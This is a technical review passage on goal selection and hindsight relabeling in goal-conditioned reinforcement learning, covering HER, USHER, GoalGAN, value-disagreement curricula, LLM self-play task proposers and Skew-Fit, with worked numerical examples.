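Broad relabeling did help RIG, probably because its reward is based on distance and so differs between steps for any goal. A step that ends 2.8 units from a goal gets a higher reward than one that ends 3.2 units away, even if nothing in the buffer has ever reached that goal. RIG also mixed these broadly chosen goals with "future" ones, which the "random" strategy did not use.

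Dense rewards are not necessarily safer. When Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded their agents based on distance to the goal, DDPG failed on all three tasks, with and without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, probably because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward.

### How relabeling shifts the training goals

We can use the five-region table to work out how HER changes the mix of training goals. Suppose the environment's goals fall evenly on the five regions, k is 4, and the relabeled goals follow the overall frequencies in the buffer. The last assumption is a simplification, because the later states of an episode depend on where the step took place. Under these assumptions, region 1 makes up 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent of the training goals, and region 5 makes up 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 percent.

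| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.06 |
| Practice goals | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| Training goals | 52% | 24% | 12% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 1.27 |

Relabeling spreads the training goals much less evenly across regions than the practice goals, and more relabeling increases the imbalance. At k = 8, region 5's share of the training goals falls to 3.1 percent.

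Relabeling gives the learner more successes to learn from. In a batch of 2,000 steps, about 80 have an original goal in region 5, but fewer than two of those come from successful attempts, because the success rate is 2 percent. About 16 more have a relabeled goal in region 5, and all of these come from episodes in which the box got there. The relabeled goals therefore provide about ten times as many examples of reaching region 5 as the original goals do, although region 5's share of the training goals is only about a quarter of its share of the practice goals.

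HER can widen coverage only by improving the policy. The next episode still has a one-in-five chance of having region 5 as its goal. A policy that has learned from those 16 steps reaches region 5 more often, so more of the later visits are there and provide more steps to relabel. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the relabeled goals shift from easy to hard as the agent improves.

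In HER, the environment's goals direct the agent toward new states. If all of those goals lay in region 1, HER would not direct the agent to move the box to region 5. If they all lay far beyond anything in the buffer, the relabeled goals might be too far from them to help, and HER fails on some tasks for this reason. The gain in control remains after training, when a user chooses the goals, because relabeled updates change the network's weights.

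### Replaying rare episodes more often

Relabeled goals tend to come from states the agent has visited often, so several methods adjust which experience the learner replays. Zhao and colleagues' maximum entropy-based prioritisation fits a density model to the sequences of goals achieved in stored episodes. If an episode has probability p under the model, the theoretical version replays it with probability proportional to p(1 − p). They prove that this never lowers the entropy of the replayed goal sequences. If we treat each of the five regions as one kind of episode, region 5's share of replay rises from 1 to 1.7 percent.

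Their implementation ranks the episodes from most common to rarest and replays each in proportion to its rank, because ranks are less sensitive to outliers. The rarest episode has nearly twice the average rank, so the learner replays it about twice as often as an average one, however rare it is. In the example, region 1 falls from 60 to 36 percent of the replayed experience, region 5 rises from 1 to 2 percent, and the entropy rises from 1.06 to 1.32 nats.

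Even this mild correction helped. To reach 99 percent success at pushing, DDPG needed 112,100 samples with prioritisation and 273,600 without it, though training with prioritisation took about 1.2 times as long as with plain DDPG. Success at pick-and-place rose from 39.3 to 76.0 percent, while sliding improved by only about one point. (Zhao and colleagues give their largest improvement as 39.34 points, but that is the baseline's success rate, and the difference is 36.7 points.) Pick-and-place alone accounts for about two thirds of the average gain of 9.15 points they report over six tasks.

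They also found that the entropy of the achieved goals rose during training. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because an arm that learns to move the box farther will spread its achieved goals under any replay rule. Replay priorities also cannot add places that the agent has never visited, as in the maze of Pitis and colleagues.

*Diversity-based Trajectory and Goal Selection with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) samples episodes more often when their achieved goals are diverse. It then relabels one step from each sampled episode and keeps only some of the relabelled steps for the batch.

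Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum-guided Hindsight Experience Replay*, let the preference for diversity fade over time. From a set B of achieved goals, the learner picks a small subset A that maximises

F(A) = λ Σ sim(gᵢ, g) + Σ max sim(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here sim measures how close two goals are. The first sum adds up the closeness of each chosen goal gᵢ to the desired goal g. The second adds up the closeness of each goal gⱼ in B to its nearest match in A, so it is large when the chosen goals represent the whole set well. The weight λ starts small and grows exponentially.

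Suppose the box has reached positions 10, 40 and 42 cm along a table, the target is at 50 cm, and the learner may pick two. Similarity is 50 minus the distance in centimetres. Positions 10 and 42 score 148 for diversity and 52 for closeness, while 40 and 42 score 120 and 82. The learner picks 10 and 42 until λ, the weight on closeness, passes 0.93, then switches to 40 and 42. Fang and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks. Their schedule favours broad training goals mainly early on, and it works only if the desired goals are known.

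### When relabeling mistakes luck for skill

All of these methods treat a relabeled success as evidence that the actions lead to the goal. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that this inference is sound, and that HER does not bias Q-learning, when the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every start.

In a random environment, hindsight experience replay (HER) can teach an agent the wrong behavior. One counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, HER reinforces the jump as a good way of getting to that place, so the agent learns to jump every time.

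We can calculate the error in a smaller example. Suppose an arm can get a box onto a shelf by flicking it or carrying it. If the arm flicks the box, the box lands on the shelf immediately with probability 1/4. Otherwise it falls to the floor, out of reach, and the arm receives a reward of −1 for each of the ten steps in the episode. If the arm carries the box, it always succeeds but receives −1 for each of the three steps it takes. Flicking has an expected return of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−10) = −7.5, so carrying, at −3, is far better.

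Now suppose half the practice goals are "shelf" and half are "floor", and that an untrained arm flicks the box whichever it is pursuing. With k = 4, the stored flicks labelled "shelf" come from two sources:

- Relabeled copies make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of all stored flicks, and every one is a success.
- Originals make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of all stored flicks, and a quarter of them, or 0.025, are successes.

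Among flicks labeled "shelf", 0.225 out of 0.30 succeed, a success rate of 75 percent instead of 25. The learner therefore values the flick at 0.25 × (−10) = −2.5 and chooses it over carrying. Most of the failed flicks are still in the buffer, but they are labeled "floor".

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias and derive a correction. Their method gives the value function two goals, one that the policy pursues and one that determines the reward, and relabels only the second. It also learns how likely each goal is to become a label, and uses this to weight each step by

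(probability of the label given s and a) / (probability of the label given s′)

In the example, a flick gets the label "shelf" with probability 0.3 overall, 0.9 if it succeeded and 0.1 if it failed. Dividing the overall probability by each of the other two gives successes a weight of 1/3 and failures a weight of 3. Successes make up 75% of the flicks labeled "shelf" and failures 25%, so their weighted shares are 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The weighted data therefore have the correct success rate, 25%.

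The formula breaks down if failures never receive the label, because weighting cannot replace missing data. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in some goals drawn uniformly from the whole goal space. This broad relabeling supplies the missing failures, although it was a poor source of successes.

In the USHER paper's tests, HER learned to drive a simulated car through red lights, while USHER waited. A robot throwing a ball in unpredictable wind succeeded 75 percent of the time with USHER and 55 percent with HER. In a simulated navigation task with a shortcut that was sometimes blocked, HER succeeded about half the time and USHER nearly always. On the physical robot, HER succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and USHER in 6 of 10, too few trials to tell the two apart. USHER matched HER on deterministic arm tasks but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

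Blier and Ollivier avoid relabeling. They take the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero and calculate the reward's contribution exactly from the goal each state achieves. Their algorithms are unbiased in random environments, but their updates vary more than HER's and they learn less efficiently in deterministic environments.

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, try to correct a different hindsight bias. They argue that the policy might not have chosen the recorded action if it had been pursuing the relabeled goal. They therefore make rewards higher for relabeled steps than for original ones, for instance by halving the penalty on relabeled steps and doubling it on original steps. This sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks.

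It does not address luck, because the proportion of successes under each label stays the same. Off-policy learning also does not require the assumption that the policy would have chosen the recorded action. If Blier and Ollivier's conditions hold in these simulated tasks, the values had no bias to correct, so the faster learning must have another cause.

### Relabeling the failures of language-model agents

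Recent work applies hindsight relabeling to agents built on language models, whose goals are written instructions. No simple function can compute such a goal from the final state, so another model has to write an instruction that the run satisfies. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find a supplier below a price cap. The agent searches seven suppliers and settles on one just above the cap, so it fails its task, but its run is a correct comparison of suppliers.

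Ding's pipeline first discards runs with serious reasoning errors. It then lists what each remaining run achieved, and a language model writes a new instruction to match. The pair of run and instruction is normally accepted only if a second, independently trained model classifies the run as carrying out the instruction. Human raters judged 97.1 percent of the accepted pairs valid on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

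Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 WebArena tasks and tested the trained models on 200 others. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on 17.8 percent of the test tasks after training on the successful runs alone. Adding the failed runs, relabeled with instructions that matched them, raised this to 26.5 percent. Relabeling them with random instructions raised it only to 20.4 percent, so most of the gain depended on the match between instruction and run. Ding trained only models from 2024, and stronger agents may gain less.

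The relabeled data also covered more kinds of task than the successful runs did, with instructions in 14 of Ding's 18 clusters compared with 11. This is coverage of training goals, not of states, because relabeling added no new runs. An older model, GPT-3.5, had produced all the first-round failures, so the trained model did not influence what the data contained.

In two further rounds, Qwen2.5-7B collected its own failures and retrained on them. Its success rate rose only to 27.9 percent and then 28.2 percent. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5 to 66.0 percent, as the improved model's remaining failures were harder to reuse.

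Other methods change more than the goal. ECHO, a 2025 prompting method that Ding compares with AgentHER, also lets an agent rewrite the intermediate steps while it is working. Ding's offline version reached 21.6 percent with the same model, possibly because rewriting steps can amplify reasoning errors. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) writes a new instruction for a navigating agent's whole route, while most earlier methods relabel only the endpoint. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabeling to robot policies that follow spoken or written commands. When a policy cannot yet do a target task, it trains on the tasks its failed attempts accomplished, and this progress is meant to carry over to the target task.

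*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) also has the agent attempt the relabeled task again. BREW builds a store of written advice from the agent's runs, and relabeling raised the share of these runs that succeeded from half to about two thirds. Success rates rose on all of its benchmarks. The second attempt can differ from the first and produce behaviour that the original data lacked. The relabeled goal then serves as a practice goal, so relabeling directly affects which data the agent collects.

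## Practising goals of intermediate difficulty

With HER alone, an agent may spend many episodes on goals it has mastered or cannot reach. Florensa and colleagues designed GoalGAN to avoid both.

### Average success and the useful band

GoalGAN's objective is average success, with no term for entropy. For a policy π and a goal g, Florensa and colleagues define

R^g(π) = P(the agent reaches g within T steps)

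and look for the policy with the highest average over the test goals. They call this average "coverage", but an agent that roamed everywhere and ignored its commands would score only for goals it hit by accident.

The test goals themselves make poor practice at first, because an untrained policy gets no reward on most of them. GoalGAN instead tries to sample evenly from the goals of intermediate difficulty:

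{ g : 0.1 ≤ R^g(π) ≤ 0.9 }

Agents practise goals of intermediate difficulty because they succeed too rarely at harder goals to learn from them and have little left to improve on easier ones. This approach assumes that practice in one area helps a little with nearby goals, and that for every reachable goal there is a policy that reaches it reliably.

In the five-region example, regions 2, 3 and 4 fall inside the band, so each gets a third of the practice, and regions 1 and 5 get none. The practice goals have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, hardly more than the 1.06 nats of the past visits. But they lie farther out, with an average region number of 3 rather than 1.6. Region 5 gets no practice even though it accounts for 37 percent of the policy's failures on evenly spread test goals. GoalGAN relies on practice in region 4 to bring region 5 within reach.

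GoalGAN estimates each goal's success rate from the attempts in the latest round of training. Most goals get at most four attempts, so an estimate can take only a few values. Florensa and colleagues point out that any lower limit between 0 and 0.25, and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1, would give almost the same labels. In effect, a goal counts as being in the band if its attempts include at least one success and one failure. With four attempts and a true success rate p, the chance of this is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

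| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Share of practice with exact success rates | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Chance of an in-band label after four attempts | 8% | 48% | 84% | 40% | 8% |
| Share of in-band labels | 4% | 25% | 45% | 21% | 4% |

The last row assumes that every region gets the same number of attempts. The labels favour region 3, where the outcome is hardest to predict, but also select a few goals from regions 1 and 5. More accurate labels barely help. When Florensa and colleagues made three new attempts at each goal just to label it, the ant learned only slightly faster.

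### Generating goals inside the band

The labels cover only goals the agent has already practised. To produce new ones, GoalGAN uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a goal, and the discriminator D gives each goal a score. With y = 1 for a practised goal g inside the band and y = 0 for one outside it, the two networks minimise

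Discriminator: E[ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

Generator: E[ D(G(z))² ]

The discriminator learns to output 1 for practised goals inside the band and −1 for everything else, including all generated goals. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator scores as 0.

To see why this works, let p, n and q be the densities of in-band, out-of-band and generated goals around some point in the goal space. The discriminator's optimal score there is (p − n − q)/(p + n + q). If n is zero, the score is 0 exactly when generated goals are as common as in-band ones. If p is zero, the score is −1, and the generator learns to avoid the area. The out-of-band goals act as negative examples, which an ordinary generative adversarial network does not have. Florensa and colleagues use them because in-band goals can be scarce, and a few positive examples alone would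 describe the band poorly.

GoalGAN then adds random noise to each generated goal, with a standard deviation of one unit per coordinate, so some goals land a little beyond those the agent has tried.

At the start of training, there may be no goals of intermediate difficulty. GoalGAN runs the untrained policy on evenly sampled goals and records where the policy goes, whether or not it succeeds. It then trains the first generator to produce those places as goals, since the policy can probably reach them again.

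The policy may forget mastered goals, because they leave the band and it stops practising them. GoalGAN therefore keeps a list of old goals and draws a third of its practice goals from it, typically 100 old goals alongside 200 new ones. A goal joins the list only if it is farther than the tolerance ε from every goal already there, which stops the list from filling with near-copies. If the listed goals were spread evenly over regions 1 to 4 in our example, region 1 would get about 8 percent of the practice and regions 2 to 4 about 31 percent each.

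### What the experiments found

Florensa and colleagues tested GoalGAN on the ant in an open ten-metre square and in a U-shaped maze, and it learned faster than all four baselines in both. Sampling goals evenly did very poorly because most of the goals were infeasible or too hard for the current policy. Adding a reward for being close to the goal made the ant stand still to avoid further penalties. The other two baselines, asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC, did better than these.

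A third test replaced the ant with a simple moving point in a maze with branching paths, where the useful goals lay in several places at once. Average success rose from 0.014 in the first iteration to 0.53 after 10, 0.78 after 30 and 0.98 after 100. The generator produced goals along all the branches without taking the number of branches as an input.

The fourth test used the narrow strip described earlier, where only about three goals in a million are feasible in six dimensions. Uniform sampling performed much worse as dimensions were added, while GoalGAN declined far less because it kept generating goals near the strip. The distance-based reward solved this task perfectly, but only because the best route is always a straight line.

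Two variants help explain the results. "GAN fit all" trains the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of its label. The added noise still spreads its goals outwards, but at a pace unrelated to the policy's progress. The ant learned more slowly with this variant. The other variant, an oracle, samples feasible goals evenly and keeps only those in the band. It needs orders of magnitude more attempts for labelling, so it serves only as an upper bound.

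GoalGAN performed almost as well as this oracle even though only about 20 percent of its goals fell in the band. The precise band may therefore matter less than avoiding too many goals that the agent has almost no chance of reaching.

In a later comparison, *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) ran HER with evenly sampled goals on the same two ant tasks. HER needed less experience than GoalGAN, even though the comparison did not count the steps GoalGAN used for labelling. HER's test was also stricter, because its ant had to be at the goal when the episode ended, whereas GoalGAN's ant only had to touch it. Off-policy learning with relabeling thus seems to have helped more on these tasks than a good choice of practice goals. The comparison does not show that practising goals of intermediate difficulty is useless, because the two agents used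 different learning algorithms, unlike the samplers that Pitis and colleagues reimplemented.

### Where practice stops expanding

GoalGAN shifts practice to new goals as the agent improves. The agent practises less in region 3 once it succeeds there more than 90 percent of the time, and starts practising in region 5 once its success rate there passes 10 percent. Coverage grows, even though the rule doesn't directly reward reaching new places, because the goals an agent can newly learn tend to lie next to the ones it has mastered. For the ant in the open square, the generated goals formed a growing ring around the start.

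The ring of practised goals stops growing where the next goals stay too hard. Suppose region 5 lies behind a door that takes twenty correct moves to open. Even after practising in region 4, the agent would almost never reach goals beyond the door, so those goals would never enter the band of intermediate difficulty. If the agent had once got through the door by chance, a sampler that weights goals by rarity would keep choosing goals there.

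Goals that depend on chance cause a different problem because they can stay in the band however long the agent practises. If the goal is for a tossed coin to land heads up, the success rate stays at 50 percent, and four attempts give an in-band label 87.5 percent of the time. Once the agent has mastered everything else, such goals could take up nearly all of its new practice. A goal of matching television static does little harm, because it never succeeds and so falls below the band. The assumption that some policy reliably reaches every reachable goal rules out goals like the coin toss, but a real environment may contain them.

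### Rewarding change instead of difficulty

Learning progress avoids the coin in principle, because it measures how fast the success rate is changing. SAGG-RIAC, which Baranes and Oudeyer developed for robots, divides the goal space into regions and practises most where competence is changing fastest. *MAGELLAN* uses the same quantity for single goals:

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

Here C is the estimated success rate and ALP is absolute learning progress. Because ALP uses the absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. GoalGAN handles forgetting with its list of old goals. Impossible and mastered goals score zero, and so does the coin goal if the estimates are exact.

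Two estimates of a goal's success rate are rarely precise enough for their difference to show learning progress. If an agent reaches a goal half the time and each estimate uses four attempts, the two estimates will differ by 27 percentage points on average, even if the agent has learned nothing. A real improvement from 25 to 40 percent is a change of only 15 points. Measuring learning progress therefore requires many attempts per goal, or pooling attempts across similar goals.

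Pooling can also cause problems. In Florensa and colleagues' tests, SAGG-RIAC kept subdividing the goal space and became biased towards areas that already had many subdivisions, which slowed its expansion. CURIOUS, a 2019 agent by Colas and colleagues, relies on groups of goals that an expert defines in advance. *MAGELLAN* argues that such groups hide differences between the goals within them and don't capture how learning in one group helps in another.

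*MAGELLAN* instead uses a language model to read a goal and predict the agent's success on it. Updating the prediction for one goal also changes the predictions for goals with similar meanings, and saved copies of older weights provide the earlier estimate. In a text-based test environment, this let an agent master every feasible kind of goal, while earlier methods failed to do so unless experts had grouped the goals for them.

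The agent still wastes some episodes on impossible goals because it sometimes picks goals at random. The share of episodes with random picks falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. With 80 percent of the goals impossible, uniform random selection would assign impossible goals to 16 percent of the later episodes.

It is unclear how much it matters whether goals are chosen by difficulty or by learning progress when chance has little effect on outcomes. Florensa and colleagues trained the ant both ways and found very similar learning curves, though measuring progress took extra attempts.

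### Disagreement, prediction and self-play

Zhang and colleagues use disagreement among value functions to look for goals at the edge of the agent's competence. They train three value functions on separately sampled batches, sample candidate goals uniformly from the goal space, and choose one with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its three predicted values.

Suppose the reward is −1 per step in a 50-step episode. For an easy goal, the predictions might be −5, −5 and −6, and for a hopeless one −49, −50 and −50. Both sets have a standard deviation of about 0.5. For a goal the agent has reached only a few times, the predictions might be −20, −35 and −45, with a standard deviation of about 10. The agent is about 22 times as likely to choose that goal as either of the others.

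A goal that can never be mastered gets little weight once the three functions have enough data to all predict failure. A goal whose outcome depends on a coin flip should also lose weight, since all three functions should settle on the same average, although limited data can keep their predictions apart for a long time. Before training, the predictions differ at random for all goals, so the first goals chosen are spread almost evenly.

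Value disagreement was tested on 13 robot-arm and robot-hand tasks, three mazes and the two ant tasks. On most of the arm, hand and maze tasks, agents learned faster with value disagreement than with uniform goal sampling and HER, or with three samplers based on learning progress or a closely related measure. Uniform sampling was competitive on some of these tasks. On the ant tasks, agents needed less experience with value disagreement than with GoalGAN. Using ten value functions worked no better than using three. The sampler also helped an agent that did no relabeling, so its benefit does not depend on HER.

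Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict success directly and favour goals with intermediate predicted success. A second model restricts practice to the neighbourhood of states the agent has reached, which removes most impossible goals. A goal decided by a coin toss would still be favoured indefinitely, because its predicted success would stay intermediate. The method represents candidate goals as a set of points that repel one another, so when the agent has mastered everything within reach, the points spread out instead of collapsing onto one spot. If a new wall then makes some goals hard again, their predicted success falls and the agent returns to practising them.

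Asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses goals without explicitly estimating their difficulty. One policy, Alice, acts first, and the state she reaches becomes the goal for a second policy, Bob. Alice gets more reward when Bob takes longer than she did, which encourages her to set goals that she can reach faster than he can. She cannot propose an impossible goal, because she has just reached it herself. However, she can also be rewarded for luck. If she tosses a coin and gets heads, Bob will fail to repeat the result half the time.

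Castanet and colleagues write that the balance between Alice and Bob is hard to maintain and usually leaves out many useful areas. Alice also needs as many episodes as Bob. Florensa and colleagues did not count Alice's episodes in their learning curves, so the method was at most half as efficient as the curves suggest.

### Language models that propose their own tasks

Developers of language models now use the same idea to generate training problems. A proposer writes tasks, and a solver attempts each one several times. The proposer serves as the goal sampler, and it learns from a reward for tasks the solver gets right only some of the time.

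In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. It writes short Python programs and then has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The solver makes eight attempts to estimate its success rate s, and the proposer's reward is

0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

This reward favours harder tasks than GoalGAN's band does. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. If the true success rate is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26 percent. In the five-region example, the average rewards would be 0.02, 0.15, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.13, highest in regions 3 and 4.

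*CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − s as a common reward for proposers and replaces it with a reward based on where a task moves the solver, which is closer to rewarding learning progress. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps only problems with mixed results over eight attempts, much as GoalGAN uses four attempts to label goals.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1 by training on its own tasks, although the tasks were all about code. Rewarding the proposer for tasks of the right difficulty contributed little to this kind of gain. In tests on a general model of the same size, the reward mattered less than showing the proposer examples of its past tasks with an instruction to write something different. The overall score was 46.8 with the full method, 45.4 when only the solver was trained, and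 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw the examples and instruction.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured how much each new program differed from the examples shown and how unusual its answer was. Both measures rose during training without being rewarded, and adding diversity rewards made no significant difference.

Other proposers quickly narrowed the range of questions they wrote. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied R-Zero, a system that writes mathematics problems. Its questions collapsed onto a few templates, almost entirely between the first and second of five rounds, and standard measures of word overlap did not detect this. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), this can happen because most systems penalise similar questions only within the current batch, so a proposer can recycle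 old questions or reword one underlying problem many times. *R-Diverse* adds a memory of past questions and penalises similarity to them, and its solvers outperform those of earlier methods.

Dineen and colleagues forced variety by blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. With a quarter blocked, the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter solver rose from 39.4 to 43.8. The same setting lowered a 4-billion-parameter solver's score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15 percent raised it to 39.3. More varied practice can therefore improve a solver, but the restriction may be too severe for a small proposer.

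The results probably differ partly because the systems check their tasks differently. R-Zero has no external checker and rewards questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Ambiguous questions produce disagreement just as hard ones do, so the proposer can earn its reward with questions whose answers are effectively random. *Absolute Zero* runs every program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, which removes most tasks that depend on chance.

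*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested how much such checks matter by varying the rewards with and without a filter for valid tasks. Removing the filter caused irreversible collapse regardless of the rewards. For tasks with no checker, such as interpreting a metaphor, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) treats the loss of diversity as an open problem and notes that difficulty is poorly defined.

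Aiming for the middle of the intermediate range does not seem to help. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed *Absolute Zero*'s reward to peak at a success rate of 50 percent. Final accuracy fell by 2 percent, and the model's outputs became predictable at about the same rate as before.

Another experiment tested whether self-play teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on familiar ones. The trained models did better than their base models when they had only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. In these small models, practice on self-chosen tasks mainly increased control over solutions the model could already produce, even as the proposed tasks became harder.

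## Giving rare states as much practice as common ones

In GoalGAN, coverage grows only as a side effect of practising at the right difficulty, whereas Skew-Fit makes coverage the objective. Pong and colleagues want practice goals to be spread evenly over every state the agent can reach, without anyone telling the agent which states those are.

A designer could sample positions on an open table evenly. Sampling images evenly is harder, because nearly every combination of values for the 2,304 pixels in Skew-Fit's images is noise that no camera would record. An agent can only learn which images are possible from the ones it has seen, and most of those show the area around the start.

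### A buffer that turns away near-duplicates

An earlier agent, DISCERN, diversified its goals without estimating how common any state was. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) gave it a buffer of 1,024 past images. DISCERN draws each practice goal at random from this buffer, so the goals it practises depend on which images the buffer keeps.

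Under the "uniform" rule, each new image has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing a random buffer entry, so the buffer comes to resemble the mix of states the agent visits. Under the "diverse" rule, a new image selected with the same probability is first compared with the random entry. If the old entry is closer to the rest of the buffer than the new image is, the new image replaces it. Otherwise, the new image replaces it only once in a thousand times. Suppose the buffer shows the box at 10, 12, 14 and 60 cm, and a new image shows it at 40 cm. If the random entry is the one at 12 cm, the new image replaces it, because 12 cm is closer to the other entries than 40 cm is. A new image at 11 cm would almost never replace the entry at 60 cm.

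The diverse rule greatly increased the buffer's coverage, especially early in training. But it measures closeness in pixels, so a large change in the background counts for more than a small movement of the box.

DISCERN also learns its own reward. A second network is trained to identify the commanded goal among four decoys, given the final image of an attempt, and the similarity measure it learns becomes the reward. In two Atari games, the agent learned to reach a large fraction of its test goals, while agents with other rewards, such as pixel distance, reached none reliably. In the submarine game Seaquest, it matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which it could not control. All the agents used the same goal buffers, so this comparison is evidence for the learned reward, not for the choice of goals.

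Warde-Farley and colleagues derive their training objective from the mutual information between goals and outcomes, but drop the goal entropy term because neither network's weights affect it. Pong and colleagues argue that a method should also increase goal entropy, and they designed Skew-Fit to do this.

### Collect, weight, resample, refit

Skew-Fit repeats five steps:

1. The agent pursues goals drawn from a generative model q, and the algorithm collects the states it visits.
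2. The algorithm uses the model to estimate the density q(s) of each collected state.
3. It gives each state the weight w(s) = q(s)^α, where the skew exponent α is negative.
4. It resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights.
5. It refits the model to the resampled states. The next goals come either from the refitted model or directly from the resampled states.

If the density estimates are exact and α is −1, a state ten times as common as another gets a tenth of the weight, so every state is equally likely to become a goal. With α = 0, all weights are equal, and the agent keeps practising whatever it has done before. Values in between flatten the distribution more slowly but depend less on the density estimates.

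Calculating the true density of the visited states would require a model of the physics and the policy. Pong and colleagues approximate this density with q, reasoning that a competent policy mostly reaches its goals.

The algorithm could skip the resampling in step 4 and instead multiply each state's influence on the model by its weight, but a single rare image might then dominate an update. In a test on door images, most of which showed the door closed, direct weighting made the variance of the updates extremely large at strong skews, while resampling kept it close to that of ordinary training. On a balanced set of test images, a model trained on the unbalanced images had a lower log-likelihood than one trained on balanced images, and resampling closed about 80 percent of that gap.

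### How strong the skew should be

In the five-region example, suppose the model estimates each region's share of past visits exactly. The practice goals then depend only on α.

| Skew exponent α | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (past visits) | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.06 |
| −0.5 | 41% | 26% | 17% | 11% | 5% | 1.41 |
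| −1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| −2.5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 11% | 86% | 0.52 |

At α = −1, region 5 is the goal 20 times as often as it would be under RIG. Below −1, rare states become goals more often than common ones, and below about −1.8 the goals are less evenly spread than the visits were. Pong and colleagues nevertheless used −2.5 for their simulated ant.

One possible reason is that their model's estimates were flatter than the true densities. If the logarithm of the estimate varied only 40 percent as much as the logarithm of the true density, α = −2.5 would produce an exactly even spread. Another is that the agent may explore faster with an uneven spread. If it set 86 percent of its goals in region 5 and reached 2 percent of those, it would succeed there about once in 58 episodes, compared with once in 250 under even practice. Pitis and colleagues found that agents explore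 slowly under even practice.

### Why repeated skewing should lead to an even spread

The convergence argument starts with a single round. Let p be the distribution of the states the agent reached and q the model's density. After resampling, the distribution is

p_α(s) = p(s) q(s)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The entropy of p_α changes with α at the rate

dH/dα = −α Var(ln q) − Cov(ln p, ln q)

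with the variance and covariance calculated under p_α. At α = 0 the first term vanishes and leaves −Cov(ln p, ln q). If the covariance is positive, the derivative is negative, so moving α slightly below zero raises the entropy. In the five-region example with exact densities, the derivative at zero is −0.67, and a skew of −0.1 raises the entropy by about 0.07 nats.

The covariance condition is mild. The states the model rates as common must tend to be the common ones, but the model can be wrong about how common they are. However, the resulting lemma guarantees only that some range of α just below zero raises the entropy, without specifying the width of that range. As α becomes more negative, the variance term counteracts this increase. With exact densities, the derivative simplifies to −(1 + α) Var(ln p), which changes sign at α = −1.

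With an inexact model, even a skew of −1 can be too strong. The Gaussian fitted to the region numbers in the earlier RIG example puts only 0.06 percent of its probability in region 5. Its log densities still have a positive covariance with the true ones, so the lemma applies. A skew of −0.5 raises the entropy to 1.47 nats, slightly more than with exact densities. But a skew of −1 gives region 5 about 75 percent of the goals and lowers the entropy to 0.87 nats.

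The limit result applies to any continuous operation on distributions that raises the entropy of every distribution except the uniform one. Applying such an operation repeatedly makes the distribution approach the uniform one. The entropy keeps rising but cannot exceed its maximum, so it converges to some level. If that level were below the maximum, applying the operation to a distribution at that level would raise the entropy further, which is a contradiction.

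For exact densities, Pong and colleagues also give a direct proof. If the policy reproduces its goals perfectly and α is −0.5, the entropy in the five-region example rises from 1.06 to 1.41, 1.55 and 1.59 nats over three rounds, and region 5's share grows from 1 to 5, 11 and 15 percent. At α = −2.5 the same perfect policy would never settle. It would spend 86 percent of its practice in region 5 in one round and 86 percent in region 1 in the next. (A buffer that retains old experience would dampen these swings.)

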